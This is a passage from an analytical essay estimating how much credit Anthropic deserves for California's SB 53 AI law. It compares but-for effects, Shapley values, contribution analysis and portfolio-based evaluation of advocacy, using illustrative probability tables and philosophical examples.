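These figures concern only whether SB 53 became law. Anthropic's effect on the text needs its own estimate, because a company could change a provision even in a bill that was certain to pass. Three details have some link to Anthropic's requests: the revenue test, the 15-day reporting deadline and the removal of contractors from the whistleblower protections. For each detail, the table lists an illustrative share of the law's total importance, with low and high estimates of the chance that the detail depended on Anthropic's advocacy.

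| Part of SB 53 | Share of the content | Low estimate | High estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue test | 10% | 20% | 50% |
| 15-day deadline | 5% | 10% | 50% |
| Exclusion of contractors | 5% | 5% | 20% |
| Everything else | 80% | 0% | 5% |

Multiplying each share by its chance and adding the results gives a range of about 3% to 13%. The revenue test contributes most to both the low and high estimates, because committee staff named Anthropic as a source for the test's original figure. All three details made developers' duties lighter than they would have been under SB 1047 or an earlier version of SB 53, so most of this effect probably weakened the law.

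However, the definition of advocacy affects the estimate more than any number in the table. The estimate leaves out the example Anthropic set by publishing its own safety policy in 2023. Suppose the duty to publish a safety framework makes up half of the law's content, and the chance that this duty depended on Anthropic's example was between 13% and 41%, the two figures calculated earlier for the chain of influence from its policy to SB 53. Counting the example would then add 7 to 20 percentage points, for a total of roughly 10% to 33%. Two people could therefore agree about everything Anthropic said to lawmakers and still disagree about whether it deserves credit for a thirtieth of SB 53 or a third.

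The estimates for passage and content also shouldn't be added. A 10% chance of having saved the whole law is not equivalent to having changed a tenth of its text, and the two effects may have been in opposite directions.

### Which number to use

Sempere recommends Shapley values because people who maximise their own but-for effects can cooperate badly. In an example he takes from Rohin Shah, Alice and Bob each have $1,000 to donate. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that produces 15 units of benefit, or each fund a separate $1,000 project that produces 10. Neither can fund the joint project alone, so each can claim a but-for effect of 15 and will prefer it to a separate project. Together they then produce 15 units instead of 20. With Shapley values, each donor would get 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for a separate one, so both would choose separate projects.

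The objection to deciding by Shapley values is that a decision should depend on what it will change. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project and can't get it back. Alice can now add 15 units by joining him or 10 by funding something else. If she goes by Shapley values, she will fund something else, and the world will be five units worse off. Parfit's indispensable rescuer would make the same mistake if she left the platform because her share was only 25 lives.

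One can combine the two approaches by treating existing commitments as fixed and dividing credit only among participants who are still deciding. Sempere points out that if only one participant is still deciding, its Shapley value equals its but-for effect. By 8 September, Wiener and the sponsors were committed to SB 53, and Newsom's staff had negotiated its text. Anthropic was therefore much more like Alice after Bob had paid, so the expected but-for effect of 0.10 was the better guide to whether an endorsement was worthwhile.

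A small but-for effect can still be a good reason to act. Parfit gives the example of an American voter in a large, closely divided state, who has perhaps a one in a hundred million chance of deciding a presidential election. If the result affects 200 million Americans, voting is worthwhile when the better candidate would benefit them, on average, by more than half the burden of voting. A company deciding whether to endorse a bill has far better odds of changing the outcome. It also can't know in advance whether its support will be redundant. In his 1988 draft, Parfit noted that contributing in such cases can't make things worse, apart from any burden on the contributor, and will make them better if enough others do their part.

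A foundation that funds several groups should estimate what would have happened without any of them. If it funds both A and C, the original weights give a 0.30 probability that the bill would have failed without either group. Evaluating each grant separately and adding the but-for effects gives only 0.20. This underestimates the foundation's impact because it leaves out cases where either group alone would have been enough.

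More often, adding but-for effects gives too large a total. On the same weights, G has a but-for effect of 1, and A and C have 0.10 each, for a total of 1.2 laws. Each figure is correct for its own hypothetical, in which one participant is missing and the others still act, but adding them counts the same failed bill more than once. *Everyone's Making This Obvious Mistake All The Time* gives the example of a debater who wins by the votes of two judges out of three. The debater and both judges were each necessary for the victory, so all three can truthfully claim all of it, but it would be a mistake to treat their claims as shares of one victory.

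The but-for effect is the right measure of influence when influence means the difference a company made, even though the separate effects of several groups don't generally sum to their combined effect. The Shapley value is better for questions of division, such as how several groups should share a prize or how much of a victory each may list in its annual report without double counting.

### Contribution analysis

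Both measures require probabilities that are hard to justify, and some evaluators prefer to avoid them. John Mayne, a Canadian specialist in public-sector performance, developed contribution analysis for programmes that nobody can test by experiment. He summarised the method in *Contribution Analysis*, a 2008 brief for ILAC, an agricultural research initiative. The evaluator first states the causal question and writes down a theory of change, meaning the steps by which the programme should produce its result and the assumptions behind each step. The evaluator then gathers existing evidence, assembles it into a "contribution story", looks for more evidence where the story is weak, and revises the story.

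Mayne thought it reasonable to credit a programme with a contribution if its theory was plausible, its activities took place, the expected chain of results followed, and the evaluator had examined other influences on the outcome. For Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53, the theory might be that a developer's support reassured undecided legislators and the governor that companies could comply. Anthropic sent its letter and testified, and committee staff quoted the letter in their analysis, so it reached its intended audience. However, no public evidence connects the letter to the next results in the chain, a legislator's vote or Newsom's signature. Other influences, such as Newsom's own expert report and the silence of Google, Meta and OpenAI, could explain the outcome without it.

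Mayne would describe the staff's response as direct influence and any effect on the law as indirect influence, where a programme has less control and the evidence is usually weaker. Evidence of direct influence can be enough if earlier research has established the rest of the causal chain. Evaluators of a vaccination programme, for example, can assume that vaccinated people become immune, but no comparable research shows that a quotation in a committee analysis leads to a bill being signed.

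The method also counts more things as causes than the but-for test does. *Making causal claims* (Mayne, 2012) defines a contributory cause as a necessary part of a package of causes that was sufficient as a whole. When G needed either A or C, G and A were one such package, and G and C were another. A and C therefore both contributed, although neither was necessary for the bill. This matches the ordinary sense that both helped, but it doesn't distinguish one of two supporters from one of fifty.

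Mayne wrote that it may be impossible to say to what extent a programme caused an outcome, or that the answer may mean little when many factors are at work. He thought evaluators could more often say whether it was reasonable to conclude that the programme had made a difference. Answering that question would leave much of the disagreement over AI laws unresolved, since few people in these disputes deny that Anthropic contributed something to SB 53.

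Contribution analysis also takes a lot of resources. Nielsen and Lemire (2026), in *Taking Stock of Contribution Analysis*, reviewed 33 articles on the method from evaluation journals and found complaints about its repeated rounds of evidence-gathering. They quote two experienced users, Delahais and Toulemonde, who could not promise a rigorous analysis of "more than a few causal issues". Nielsen and Lemire still want quality standards for the method. Budhwani and McDavid (2017), in *Contribution Analysis*, also identified methodological problems in applying it. Using it to study lobbying carries a risk, because the analysis starts from a single actor's theory of change. If Anthropic, Encode and the governor's office each commissioned an analysis, all three could receive a credible story in which their own work mattered.

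### Judging advocates over many campaigns

Another response is to stop trying to divide credit for individual laws. In 2011 the political scientist Steven Teles and the policy analyst Mark Schmitt argued in the Stanford Social Innovation Review that evaluating a single advocacy project is almost impossible. They wrote that no successful campaign is the work of one organisation, although many groups will claim to have been decisive. They compared the campaign for American health care reform, which succeeded in 2010, with the campaign for a cap on carbon emissions, which failed in the Senate. Both had years of preparation, large budgets and broad coalitions, and their results may have differed mainly because of luck.

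Teles and Schmitt advised foundations to judge their grants as a portfolio over as long a period as possible, and to evaluate advocates rather than individual campaigns. A good advocacy organisation can read a changing political situation and adapt to its opponents. It may also create benefits that others get credit for, such as training staff who move on to more prominent groups. They suggested that evaluators find out which organisations policymakers and other advocates trust, combining unreliable sources as an intelligence analyst would. They recognised that advocates' accounts of themselves and each other can be biased, as can other measures of reputation.

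Three evaluators at the Walton Family Foundation, Holley, Carr and King, disagreed in a later article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review. They thought foundations could evaluate advocacy with the same tools they used for services if each group specified in advance what it would do, what should change as a result and how anyone could verify it. Their example was the New Teacher Project, which published a 2009 report on schools' failure to distinguish good teachers from bad ones. Education Secretary Arne Duncan soon cited it in a speech. For a later report, the foundation measured success by media coverage and downloads.

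These measures are objective, but they mostly record attention. Duncan's speech shows that he knew about the report and found it useful, but he might have pursued the same policy without it. Teles later called download counts "vanity metrics" in an interview for Firetail's *A shield not a sword*. Setting goals in advance does help in one way, because it prevents an advocate from claiming afterwards that it had wanted whatever happened. Anthropic's letter on SB 1047 is useful evidence for the same reason.

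*Assessing Advocacy*, in Stanford Social Innovation Review, offers a compromise between trained judgment and fixed measures. Its framework rates a campaign on nine conditions, including effective champions and favourable timing, to support expert judgment when funders compare possible investments. These ratings can help predict which campaigns will succeed, but a campaign with excellent conditions may be among those that least need another supporter.

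Teles and Schmitt's advice is sensible for a foundation choosing whom to fund, but less useful for someone who wants to know whether Anthropic changed a particular law, since advocates can be irrelevant to a bill or happen to be decisive regardless of their skill. In the interview with Firetail, Teles thought people almost always read too much into political success, and he warned against inferring a good strategy from a bill that passed, because its advocates may have been lucky.

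Researchers also cannot easily replace judgment with statistics by studying a company's record across many bills. Suppose the bills a company supports would pass half the time without it, and its support raises their chance to 60%, a very large effect by the standards of lobbying research. Even if researchers knew the 50% figure exactly, they would need about 190 bills to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Anthropic has campaigned prominently on only a handful of AI laws, often alongside the same allies, so its successes and failures are not independent of each other.
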